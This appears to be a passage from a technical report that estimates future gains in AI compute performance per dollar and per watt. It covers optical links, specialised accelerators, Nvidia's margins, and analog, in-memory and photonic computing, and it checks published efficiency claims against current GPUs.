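SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of inference on Nvidia's B200 in groups of 8 and the closely related GB200 in groups of 72, at three speeds per user. At the lowest speed, a million tokens cost $0.070 on the small groups and $0.057 on the large ones. The costs were $0.260 and $0.085 at the middle speed, and $0.778 and $0.989 at the highest. The larger group was therefore 3.1 times as cost-effective at the middle speed but 21% less cost-effective at the highest. In another set of SemiAnalysis results, with at most 38 requests at once, the larger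 group was cheaper at only one of three speeds.

The results per megawatt are mixed too. SemiAnalysis found that the larger group produced 20% fewer tokens at one speed, 65% more at another and about the same number at the third. All these systems use copper links, so the comparison tests the value of larger groups but not of optics.

The estimates for optical groups come from simulations. Bernadskiy and colleagues calculate that Lightmatter's technology would make training a large mixture-of-experts model 2.7 times as fast. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) simulates prompt processing with four times the link bandwidth and groups of up to 1,152 chips. On a B300 system, prompt processing was 2.2 to 2.9 times as fast. But each of those figures is the best result from a range of settings, and the gains were modest where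 arithmetic limited speed. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the Lightmatter paper.

*ChipLight* (2026), a separate simulation of training, supports the general pattern. Optical links helped most in very large clusters, where communication limited throughput, while improving the optical network made little difference in small ones.

### A range for the 2030s

For training, a reasonable central estimate is a 1.15-fold gain in performance per dollar over ten years. It combines a 5% saving on the cluster with a 10% increase in the share of peak performance achieved. The high estimate combines the 7% saving with a 1.28-fold gain from larger groups. The low estimate is no gain, because developers can keep using copper and pluggable modules if optics remain expensive or unreliable.

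If chips spend 20% of inference time waiting for links and optics cut that wait to a quarter, the whole task runs 1.18 times as fast. The high estimate is 1.95 times as fast, based on the 65% of prompt-processing time that Madhavan and colleagues cite for systems with slow links. Both estimates assume that extra optics within groups cost as much as co-packaging saves between groups. Quadrupling the bandwidth at 5 picojoules per bit would also add about 10% to the cluster's power use, so the gains per watt are smaller.

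| Gain over ten years | Low | Central | High | Central, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training per dollar | 1.0 | 1.15 | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| Training per watt | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1% |
| Inference per dollar | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8% |
| Inference per watt | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1% |

Only the 5% saving on training belongs in all-in FLOP/s per dollar, while the other 10% belongs in the share of peak achieved. The high estimates for inference also can't be multiplied by those for faster memory, because a chip that spends 90% of its time reading memory can't also spend 65% waiting for links.

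## Estimating gains from specialised chips and lower margins

Faster memory and links improve the hardware around an accelerator's arithmetic units. A dollar can also buy more computation if designers leave out circuits that neural networks don't need, or if chip sellers accept lower profit margins. Price comparisons between chips often don't separate these two gains.

### What specialisation removes

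A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy and area to fetch, decode and reorder instructions. It also has large caches, which keep recently used data on the chip for reuse, and arithmetic units for formats that neural networks don't use, such as the 64-bit numbers common in scientific computing. A neural-network chip can omit most of this. Google's first TPU, for example, multiplied only 8-bit integers. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) puts the TPU's energy efficiency on neural networks at 80 times that of ordinary processors.

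GPUs have less waste left to remove, since by Dally's figures instruction handling now adds only 16–22% to the energy their matrix units use for calculation. Specialised chips have more to gain from keeping data close to the arithmetic units. *Domain-Specific Hardware* (2020), singularitykchen's notes on a research paper, reports that reading on-chip memory takes about a hundredth of the energy of reading off-chip memory.

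### Four kinds of specialised chip

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use systolic arrays, the grids of multiplying cells described earlier. One instruction starts the whole grid, and each input passes from cell to cell, so a 128-by-128 grid uses each input 128 times per fetch. But the work has to fit the grid, and a matrix with only 64 columns leaves half the cells idle. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, a TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, a Trainium2 4.4 times and Nvidia's GB300 2.3 times, although these figures use different kinds of prices.

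Groq's chips keep a model's weights in on-chip memory (SRAM) instead of HBM. Groq's software schedules all data movement in advance, so the chip doesn't need caches. Memory capacity limits this design, as Groq's first chip had only 230 megabytes of SRAM. Nvidia now makes a rack of such chips, the Groq 3 LPX. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that it was in production by August 2026.

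Cerebras makes one chip out of almost a whole wafer. Its WSE-3 measures about 46,000 mm² and holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Data can cross the chip without leaving the silicon. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip that size would have about 46 defects, so Cerebras builds in spare cores and routes data around the faulty ones. If the wafer costs $16,000, the silicon comes to about $360 per gigabyte of SRAM, compared with $16.60 for HBM in mid-2026, although the same silicon also contains the arithmetic units. Newer nodes will not reduce the cost per gigabyte much, because SRAM cells have barely shrunk since N5.

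Taalas, a Toronto start-up, takes specialisation furthest by building the weights of a single model into the circuit. Its HC1 chip runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, at 16,960 tokens a second on about 200 watts. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that this is 48 times the speed of Nvidia's GPUs and 8.5 times that of Cerebras' chip. Both that article and Lilly's *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (2026) report that AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. The owner of an HC1 can adjust the model with a small set of extra weights, but any larger change requires a new chip.

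Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters (1.6 terabytes) show how much these chips give up in capacity.

| Chip | Weights one chip can hold | Chips needed to hold Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 gigabytes | 6 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 gigabytes | 36 |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion parameters | 350 |
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 gigabytes | 6,800 |

The speed comparison also overstates the specialised chips' advantage. It implies about 350 tokens a second for an Nvidia GPU, which is roughly the speed for a single user. (At 8 terabytes a second, a B200 can read the model's 16 gigabytes of 16-bit weights 500 times a second.) If the GPU served 100 users at 175 tokens a second each, half the implied speed, it would produce 17,500 tokens a second in total, slightly more than the HC1. The GPU would draw at least five times as much power, so the HC1 would still be far ahead per watt, but its gain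 per dollar could be small or large depending on its price. Epoch AI's price data leave out Groq and Cerebras, so they have no comparable performance-per-dollar figures either.

### What smaller transistors add without a new design

*Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science journal, estimates how much deep learning gains from smaller transistors alone. *Defying Moore* divides a workload's running time into shares limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by latency (delays that neither more arithmetic nor more bandwidth would remove). It then speeds up each share separately:

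speedup = 1 ÷ (r_c/s_c + r_b/s_b + r_l/s_l)

Here r_c, r_b and r_l are the three shares, and s_c, s_b and s_l are their speedups. Between 12 nm and 3 nm, arithmetic on a die of the same size becomes 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many units fit and each runs 2.2 times as fast. Memory bandwidth stays the same, since designers can attach the same HBM to a chip on either node. Latency improves more slowly than area, and taking the square root of 6.7 gives a speedup of 2.6.

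For language models, the study uses shares of 64%, 26% and 10%:

1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

Traditionally, three doublings of transistor density would have meant an eightfold gain. Memory takes up most of the remaining time, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the speedup only to 3.4-fold. For MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks, the gain is just 2.1-fold.

The formula predicts the performance gains of real chips reasonably well. It estimates that Nvidia's A100 should run BERT, a 2018 language model, 2.3 times as fast as its predecessor, the V100, and the measured figure was 2.1. For a recommendation model, it predicts 1.8, and the measured figure was 1.2. Its errors are mostly overestimates.

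But the 2.9 estimate depends on two assumptions that don't hold for large training runs. The 64% share comes from BERT, whereas large models spend more of their training time on big matrix multiplications, which need little memory traffic. With 90% of the time in arithmetic and 5% in each of the other two, the same formula gives 7.6, close to the traditional eightfold gain. Memory bandwidth has also kept growing. If it rose fourfold between the two nodes, the formula would give 6.8 with the original shares. The 2.9 is therefore a fair estimate of the gain from a shrink alone on memory-heavy work, but not a limit on accelerators.

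### A 12 nm design against the A100 and H100

The second half of *Defying Moore* concerns Galileo, a 12 nm chip that exists only as a computer model. A GPU manages thousands of threads at once and needs large register files to store their data. Galileo instead has many small tiles, each with a simple processor and a vector unit. A tile can push data directly to the tiles that will need it. The results below are averages over the MLPerf workloads.

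| | Smaller Galileo against A100 | Larger Galileo against H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes compared | 12 nm and 7 nm | 12 nm and 5 nm |
| Die area | 59% | 99% |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 104% | 78% |
| Inference speed | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Training speed | 2.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Modelled energy efficiency, inference | 7-fold | 3.8-fold |

The smaller Galileo has almost the same peak speed as the A100, so its whole advantage comes from keeping its arithmetic units busy. The A100 must therefore have averaged about 40% of its peak speed or less on these workloads. Developers of large models also reach about 40%, so a perfect design could speed up their training at most 2.5-fold.

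There are good reasons to discount these results. They compare a simulation of one chip with measurements of another, and the workloads are small by current standards. The larger Galileo has 32 gigabytes of memory, against the H100's 80. It also performed worse than the H100 on BERT training, where the H100 switches to 8-bit numbers automatically. The energy figures look especially optimistic. Both chips are rated at 350 watts, so by that measure the larger Galileo does 1.4 times as much inference per watt, not 3.8 times. A new design also needs software as good as Nvidia's before it can reach its modelled speed, a hurdle acknowledged in the study.

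On the other hand, Galileo is made on an older node than the H100, and the same design at 5 nm would probably beat the H100 by more.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff give a reason not to extrapolate a gain like Galileo's. They divide a chip's total improvement by the part that better transistors explain, and call the result the chip specialisation return:

specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain from better transistors

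They estimated the denominator with a model built from the datasheets of 2,613 processors and GPUs, then applied the model to several kinds of specialised chip.

Bitcoin mining is the clearest case, because miners compute the same function over and over. The best mining chips did about 600,000 times as much work per square millimetre as an ordinary processor. The switch to dedicated chips brought roughly a thousandfold gain. Performance then rose another 510-fold over about three and a half years, but better transistors account for a factor of 307 and specialisation for a factor of only 1.7. On graphics cards, video-game frame rates and energy efficiency rose 13- to 16-fold, with specialisation contributing a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. For the best video decoders, that factor fell below 1.

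Neural networks for image recognition did better at first. Their specialisation return on reconfigurable chips rose up to sixfold within a few years, though Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected it to level off as the field matured. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, such plateaus are partly due to "computational confinement", in which a simple, fixed calculation leaves few ways to improve on a sensible first design. Matrix multiplication is also simple and fixed, so AI chips may face the same limit.

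Nvidia's recent chips fit this pattern. From the H100 to Rubin, the number of transistors rose 4.2-fold and 16-bit speed rose fourfold, so the specialisation return, measured against transistor count alone, was about 0.95. At 8 bits, speed rose 8.75-fold and the return was 2.1, but chipmakers are also running out of shorter formats to use.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff set the limit on accelerator gains too early. They assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at 5 nm, but the more advanced N2 process has since entered production. They projected that the image-recognition chips would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast before reaching that limit. Their more lasting point is that stable algorithms are the easiest to specialise for but run out of improvements soonest. Changing algorithms leave more improvements to find, but they can make a specialised chip obsolete.

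The HC1 is the extreme case because it has one model fixed in the chip. If a GPU stays useful for five years and a fixed-model chip for only one, the fixed chip has to do five times as much work per dollar each year to match the GPU's value. It might be economical for a small model that a company uses unchanged in millions of devices or calls, but not for a frontier model that its developer replaces every few months. It also cannot train new models.

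OpenAI's Jalapeño suggests that moderate specialisation works better. OpenAI and Broadcom designed it from scratch for running language models, and took about 16 months from hiring the first engineers to sending the design to the factory. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) reports that on several leading open models, the chip beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that Shan, Xie and Nanos had been able to test. They credit the close fit between hardware and software, and point out that the chip isn't tuned to any one part of inference. Jalapeño is good evidence that GPUs are still not the best possible inference chips, but one chip isn't enough to tell how often designers can repeat such a gain.

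A reasonable central estimate of the remaining one-time gain from specialised chips is 1.1-fold for training and 1.4-fold for inference, based on Galileo's results against the H100. Its results against the A100 can serve as high estimates, at 2.2-fold and 2.5-fold. The low estimate is no gain, since Nvidia has already adopted most of the ideas that once set specialised chips apart. These gains come mainly from reaching a higher share of peak performance, so they overlap with the gains from faster memory and better links. For a developer who already reaches 40% of peak, all three combined cannot raise training speed more than 2.5-fold. For performance per watt, 1.2-fold is a safer central estimate, in line with Dally's figures for the remaining instruction overhead.

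### Separating design from margin

A TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300 in Epoch AI's data (5.88 ÷ 2.33). This ratio combines any gain from specialised design with a difference in margins, because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit.

Nvidia's gross margin was 73.4% in the autumn of 2025. If that margin applied equally to every product, the GB300 would cost Nvidia 26.6% of its selling price. Priced at cost, the GB300 would give 2.33 ÷ 0.266 = 8.8 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its market price, well above the TPU's 5.9.

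Part of the GB300's lead comes from its fast 4-bit mode. A GB300 provides about 1.55 times as many 8-bit operations per dollar as an H100 at market prices, and 5.8 times as many at Nvidia's production cost, which is almost exactly the TPU's figure.

So the TPU's advantage over the GB300 in peak performance per dollar comes mostly or entirely from a lower margin. The comparison isn't exact. Google's price still includes its partners' profit, so the TPU may be somewhat cheaper to produce than it appears, and Nvidia's margin on the GB300 may differ from its average. But the comparison gives no reason to think that replacing GPUs with systolic arrays would make peak operations much cheaper to produce.

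### How much a lower margin could save

Removing a margin that makes up a share m of the buyer's total cost raises price-performance by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − m), as with free networking. A share of 25% gives a 1.33-fold gain, and a share of 60% gives a 2.5-fold gain. Replies under Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* include arguments for each share.

The 60% saving is an upper limit. The all-in cost per H100 is about $49,000, of which the server accounts for $33,800, or 69%. If 90% of the server's price were margin, removing that margin would save about $30,000, or roughly 60% of the total. But Nvidia's average margin is below 90%, and part of the server's price goes to other suppliers for parts such as processors and memory.

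The 25% comes from a later estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre costing about $50 billion, of which $22 billion, or 44%, goes to Nvidia. The reply gives no margin, but a 25% share implies that about 57% of Nvidia's part is profit. The assumed margin (90% against 57%) and the share of the budget it applies to (69% against 44%) contribute about equally to the gap between the two estimates. Much of the difference in budget share comes from buildings and power equipment, which make up about 10% of the cost in the H100 calculation and 32% in the later one.

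Nvidia's actual margin lies between the two assumptions. At a 75% margin, its profit would be 33% of the gigawatt data centre's cost, and removing that profit would give a 1.5-fold gain. Another commenter expects a fourfold gain, which is correct for the chip's price alone but not for a whole data centre.

| Cost counted | Assumed margin | Margin as a share of total cost | Gain if it disappeared |
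|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's products alone | 75% | 75% | 4-fold |
| H100 system, $49,000 per chip | 90% of the server price | About 60% | 2.5-fold |
| One-gigawatt data centre, $50 billion | 75% of Nvidia's part | 33% | 1.5-fold |
| One-gigawatt data centre, $50 billion | 57% of Nvidia's part | 25% | 1.33-fold |

Margins won't fall to zero, because a chip designer has to pay for research and staff out of them. Nvidia's operating expenses are small, at 8% of revenue in its latest quarter ($9.2 billion of $115.8 billion). If its gross margin fell from 75% to 50%, its prices would halve. The $50 billion data centre would then cost $39 billion, a 1.28-fold gain.

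### Whether competition is lowering margins

Despite the new competitors, Nvidia's reported gross margin rose from 72.5% in mid-2025 to 75.0% in each of the first two quarters of its 2027 fiscal year, which began in late January 2026. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported a margin of 74.8% and twice the revenue of a year earlier.

Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It attributes the fall to the cost of memory, not pressure from rivals. Financial News (2026) reported in August that Nvidia expected margins to narrow because of memory prices, and S&P Global (2026) relayed the same warning from its management.

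A margin that falls because costs rise does not help buyers. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $25 to make. If the cost rises to $28.50 and the price stays the same, the margin drops from 75% to 71.5%, but the buyer still gets the same computation for $100. Buyers could even pay more. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027.

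Competitors may not undercut Nvidia by much either. Google and Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs to outside customers. At the late-2025 figures, they could charge enough for a TPU v6e that 60% of the price was margin above Google's procurement cost, and still match the GB300's performance per dollar. As long as buyers want more accelerators than the industry can make, a rival has little reason to charge less. Companies that design chips for their own use, such as Google, Amazon and now OpenAI, avoid Nvidia's margin more directly. Their chips were still a small part of the market at the end of 2025, when Nvidia received at least 80% of the spending that Epoch AI tracks.

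Flat spending would change these conditions, because suppliers who had built factories for a growing market would have to compete for the same budgets. A reasonable estimate of the one-time gain from lower margins is therefore 1.3-fold per all-in dollar, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5. At an improvement of 1.4-fold a year, this gain equals about nine months of progress. If margins fall before spending levels off, the gain will come in the late 2020s and add nothing to growth in the 2030s. Lower margins will not change performance per watt in either case.

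## Judging analog, in-memory and optical computing

The specialised chips compared so far all do digital arithmetic, while analog and optical chips multiply using a physical process, such as current flowing through a device or light passing through a filter. Researchers have reported energy savings of 100-fold to 70,000-fold for such designs. Most of these figures cover only part of a system or come from simulations and projections, and the savings are much smaller when the designs are compared with current digital hardware.

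### How a crossbar multiplies

An analog crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device stores one weight as its conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is the voltage times the conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents entering a column wire add up, so each column's total current is one entry of the matrix-vector product.

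Suppose the two inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the weights are conductances of 10 to 40 microsiemens (µS).

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, 0.2 V | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 30 µS gives 6 µA |
| Row 2, 0.1 V | 20 µS gives 2 µA | 40 µS gives 4 µA |
| Total current | 4 µA | 10 µA |

The grid does all four multiplications and both additions in one step. Conductances can't be negative, so chips usually represent a weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

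The weights also stay in the crossbar, so it avoids the memory traffic that slows digital chips when they generate text for few users.

### Where the saving is lost

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert its inputs into voltages and the column currents back into numbers. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites an analysis of one design in which converters and other supporting circuits took about half the energy and a third of the area. When noise is the limit, each extra bit of output resolution roughly quadruples the power needed, because halving random noise takes four times as many measurements. Going from 4 bits to 8 takes about 256 times the power.

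Floating-point inputs make this harder. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) explains that short floating-point formats cover a wide range of values, and the hardware has to resolve the whole range even if each number has few significant digits. In the paper's energy model, adjusting the signal's scale inside the array adds four bits of range without using more energy.

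A chip could avoid most conversions by staying analog from one layer to the next, but each layer's errors would then carry over into the next. Language models tolerate only a little noise. *FCDC* (2026) simulated analog attention in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Noise of 1.5% per memory cell raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, by 6.5%. Noise of 2.5% raised it by 29%, and noise of 4% raised it by 439%.

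The devices also differ from one another, and their conductances drift. According to Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, a developer therefore can't train a network once and copy it to every chip. Each chip needs its own fine-tuning and may need recalibration later.

Rewriting wears out some kinds of device, but this hardly matters for fixed weights, which the operator programs once. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* points out that attention, by contrast, multiplies by numbers that the model produces while it runs. Storing those numbers in the devices would mean repeated rewriting.

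Wire resistance limits the size of each array. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) uses 64 × 64 arrays for this reason. Smaller arrays need more converters for the same arithmetic.

### Digital in-memory computing

A chip can also compute inside its memory digitally, with small multipliers and adders placed among the memory cells. The results are exact, and the chip needs no converters between analog and digital. But the cells are usually SRAM, which takes up a lot of space.

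*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares several recent chips, including a digital SRAM design that does 62.8 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). The title of the paper on that design gives 444 TOPS/W, apparently for numbers with fewer bits. The chip holds only about 131,000 weights, and the 62.8 figure excludes the energy for loading new ones. At HBM's 3 picojoules per bit, loading an 8-bit weight takes 24 picojoules, while one multiply-and-add takes about 0.03. The chip has to use each weight about 750 times before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the loading.

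Large models need far more storage than either kind of chip has offered until recently. The table shows how much silicon it would take to hold Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, ignoring defects and wafer edges.

| In-memory design | Weights per mm² | Wafers to hold Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, phase-change memory, 2023 | 68,000 | 590 |
| Digital SRAM, 2026 | 140,000 | 280 |
| IBM and Micron, stacked flash, 2026 | 5 million | 8 |

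Six Rubins can hold the same model. Their processor dies take up about a seventh of a wafer, plus the HBM.

### IBM's analog chips

In 2023 IBM published a chip that stores weights in phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline. *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips* describes the largest test, a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five chips. Its accuracy was within about one percentage point of the software version's. The best chip reached 12.4 TOPS/W, while Narayanan and colleagues list 20 TOPS/W for a single array of this design. A second IBM chip, with about 4 million weights, ran an image classifier at 9.8 TOPS/W per array.

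A Rubin rack is a hard baseline to beat. Counting all the power the rack draws, it peaks at 1.3 trillion operations per second per watt at 16-bit precision, 5.7 trillion at 8-bit and 11.5 trillion at 4-bit. IBM's figures are at most a few times higher, even though they leave out most of a comparable system.

The 2026 chip from IBM and Micron bonds a logic die to a wafer of 3D flash memory. It holds about 25 million weights in 48 layers and computes with one layer at a time. Narayanan and colleagues used it to run an image classifier with 11 million weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the classifier scored 96.0%, against 96.4% in software. On the harder CIFAR-100, it scored 76.6%, against 79.8%.

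Its efficiency was 4.2 TOPS/W, including the converters but not the steps done in software, and its errors were comparable to those of digital arithmetic with 3-bit weights. Storage density rose about 75-fold over the 2023 speech chip, while energy efficiency fell. The chip does 0.58 trillion operations per second per square millimetre. Rubin does about 11 trillion 8-bit operations on the same area of processor silicon, 19 times as many, which makes it hard for the flash chip to compete on cost for large batches. (The flash itself takes up only a twentieth of the counted area, so better supporting circuits could narrow the gap.)

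Some studies omit the converters from their main power figure. In *A Dual‐Programmable 2M NOR Flash Architecture for Energy‐Efficient In‐Memory Computing*, for example, that figure is voltage times current in the memory devices, and the converters and drivers are covered only in the supplement. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) uses a broader measure. It gives each part of a language model only as much converter resolution as that part needs, and estimates a 7- to 10-fold gain in system-level efficiency over 8-bit digital arithmetic for the model's linear layers. The estimate excludes the multiplications inside attention.

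### Multiplying with light

The simplest optical design encodes each input as the brightness of a beam and each weight as the share of light that a modulator lets through. A beam of brightness 0.8 passing through a modulator set to 50% comes out at 0.4. A photodetector then adds up all the beams that reach it.

Another design uses interferometers. Each one splits light into two paths, delays one slightly and recombines them, so the delay determines how much light leaves through each output. A mesh of interferometers can carry out a whole matrix multiplication. *LightIN* did this for 4 × 4 matrices.

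Multiplying a vector by an n × n matrix takes 2n² operations but only about 2n conversions, one for each input and output. The conversion energy per operation is therefore the energy of one conversion divided by n. If a conversion takes 10 picojoules, the conversion energy per operation is 0.16 picojoules for n = 64 and 0.01 for n = 1,024. The same arithmetic applies to electronic crossbars. Optical arrays can in principle grow larger because light doesn't have to charge long wires, but optical losses and noise limit their size in practice.

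*LightMat-HP* (2026) shows the effect in a combined optical and electronic system. Its efficiency rose 32-fold, from 1.23 to 39 billion operations per second per watt, as the matrices grew from 16 × 16 to 1,024 × 1,024. Even the higher figure is about 3% of Rubin's 16-bit efficiency.

Optical processors can do multiplications with light, but the weights still come from electronic memory. Light beams ordinarily pass through one another without interacting, so nonlinear steps such as softmax are usually done electronically too. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* acknowledges that moving data would limit overall efficiency even if arithmetic took almost no energy.

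### The optical experiments

Lightmatter's processor, published in *Nature* in 2025, is the most complete demonstration. Its four 128 × 128 optical cores ran unmodified image, language and game-playing models. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua et al., 2026) reports that one image classifier kept 97.8% of its 32-bit accuracy without retraining. The processor does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.82 TOPS/W. The efficiency figure includes power for the control electronics but not the host server.

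Each core measures 14 × 25 mm, according to Physics World. The four cores together have about 1.7 times the area of an H100 die and do about a fifteenth as many 16-bit operations per second. Larger arrays could improve performance, and the team thinks one of 512 × 512 would fit on a single die.

*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025), in the same issue of *Nature*, describes Lightelligence's processor, which has a 64 × 64 optical array with more than 16,000 optical components. The company's researchers put its delay at 3 nanoseconds per multiplication and its accuracy at 7.6 bits. It solved optimisation problems about 100 times as fast as commercial GPUs. These problems need many small multiplications one after another, so a short delay helps far more than it would with a large language model. The researchers don't give the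 processor's energy use.

Microsoft's machine, described in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025), combines light with analog electronics. It ran an "equilibrium" network, which applies the same layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. The signal stays analog throughout. The machine holds 256 weights and can handle 4,096 by processing them in groups, one after another. Its classifications of small images of digits and clothing almost always matched those from a simulation of the hardware. But the digital layers before and after the optical part hold about 98% of the weights in the smaller model.

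The widely quoted 500 TOPS/W is a projection for a machine with 100 million weights, about 400,000 times as many as the current one holds. Kalinin and colleagues compare it with 4.5 TOPS/W for a GPU. The equilibrium networks they tested took about nine iterations per input, and a simulation of one ran about nine times slower than a comparable single-pass network. Unless the extra iterations improve the answers, they reduce the efficiency gain over the GPU from about a hundredfold to about 12-fold. The team expects to need 1,000 modules, each about 4 cm across, for 2 billion weights, and at that rate Kimi K3 would need 1.4 million modules.

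*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system built around a much smaller optical array, with nine inputs and three outputs. The system correctly classified 98.1% of handwritten digits and 72.0% of 400 CIFAR-10 images. A single multiplication had an average error of 19%, and averaging four runs reduced this to 11%.

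Meyer and colleagues project 0.022 TOPS/W for the whole system and give 5.65 for Nvidia's H200. The H200 figure assumes sparse computation, so its advantage on dense computation is about 130-fold. Loading new weights takes 62 milliseconds, long enough for the array to process 62 million inputs at the projected speed. The researchers attribute the delay to the control electronics rather than the optical devices.

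| System | Size tested | TOPS/W | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM phase-change speech chips | 45 million weights | 12.4 | Best of five chips |
| IBM and Micron flash | 11 million weights | 4.2 | Measured, with converters |
| Lightmatter | Four 128 × 128 arrays | 0.82 | Processor and its control electronics |
| Kalinin and colleagues | 256 weights at a time | 500 | Projected for 100 million weights |
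| Meyer and colleagues | 9 × 3 array | 0.022 | Projected, whole system |
| Nvidia Rubin | 72-GPU rack | 1.3 (16-bit), 5.7 (8-bit) | Whole rack at peak |

The figures use different precisions, so small differences mean little.

### Why training is harder

In-memory computing has less to offer training, because memory traffic seldom limits it. Training also changes the weights constantly, in very small steps. The best devices cited in *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* have 2,048 conductance levels. If these cover weights from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.001 apart, so a change of 0.0001 is too small to store. Wear is another problem, because with batches of 20 million tokens, a run of 20 trillion tokens updates every weight a million times.

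Many devices also respond unevenly, so a pulse that raises the conductance and one that lowers it don't cancel out. *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2024) explains that earlier methods either added up the weight changes digitally, which limits the speedup, or needed almost perfectly set reference devices. Its two new algorithms remove the need for a precise reference, but noise, uneven response, fading and wear still rule out many materials. *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* has since tested an algorithm of this kind on real devices made with a very old manufacturing process.

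Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, suits analog circuits poorly because it needs extra circuitry whose imperfections distort the gradients. Ulmann and colleagues describe equilibrium propagation as an alternative. The circuit first settles freely, then settles again while a weak force pushes its outputs towards the right answer. The difference between the two states at each device shows how to change that device's weight. This avoids sending error signals back through the network, but to adopt it, a frontier developer would have to replace its training method as well as its chips.

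### Checking a thousandfold claim

Six checks usually show how much of a very large claimed gain would reach a buyer.

1. Count all the energy, including converters, memory, control circuits and the parts of the model that run elsewhere.
2. Require equal accuracy on a model people would use.
3. Compare with current digital hardware that is well used and running at similar precision.
4. Estimate the cost per chip from its area and the amount of work it does.
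5. Ask whether existing models and software run on it.
6. Add the years until volume production, and let the digital baseline improve in the meantime.

Leroux and colleagues' analog attention circuit is a good test case because they claim it uses 70,000 times less energy than an H100 and publish enough detail to check the claim. The circuit stores the attention cache as charges on tiny capacitors, which are quick to rewrite. It sends results from one multiplication to the next as pulses of varying length, without full analog-to-digital converters. With a window of 1,024 earlier tokens, generating one token takes 6.1 nanojoules per attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). Digital control accounts for about two thirds of that energy.

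The claim covers only attention. If attention takes 30% of a system's energy, eliminating that energy use would improve overall efficiency 1.43-fold. Leroux and colleagues acknowledge that large overall savings would require improving every component.

The adapted models are slightly less accurate than the public ones. An adapted version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0% for the public model. The larger version scored 51.7%, compared with 55.1%. Both adapted models beat digital models trained from scratch for the same number of steps, so shorter training may explain the gap.

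The baseline accounts for most of the 70,000. The H100 processed a single small sequence, which left most of the chip unused. Each head's cache holds about 131,000 numbers, and reading them at 16 bits each and 3 picojoules per bit takes 6.3 microjoules. The H100's measured energy use was about 70 times that.

| Digital baseline | Energy per token and head | Analog advantage |
|---|---|---|
| H100 as measured | 430 microjoules | 70,000-fold |
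| Reading a 16-bit cache from HBM | 6.3 microjoules | 1,000-fold |
| Reading a 4-bit cache from HBM | 1.8 microjoules | 290-fold |
| 4-bit cache in on-chip SRAM, with arithmetic | 0.03 microjoules | 5-fold |

The two HBM rows count only memory traffic, so a real GPU would use more energy. The last row assumes that on-chip memory uses a hundredth of the energy of HBM and that a multiply-and-add takes 0.1 picojoules. This rough estimate suggests that most of the saving comes from keeping the cache on the chip, which a digital design can also do.

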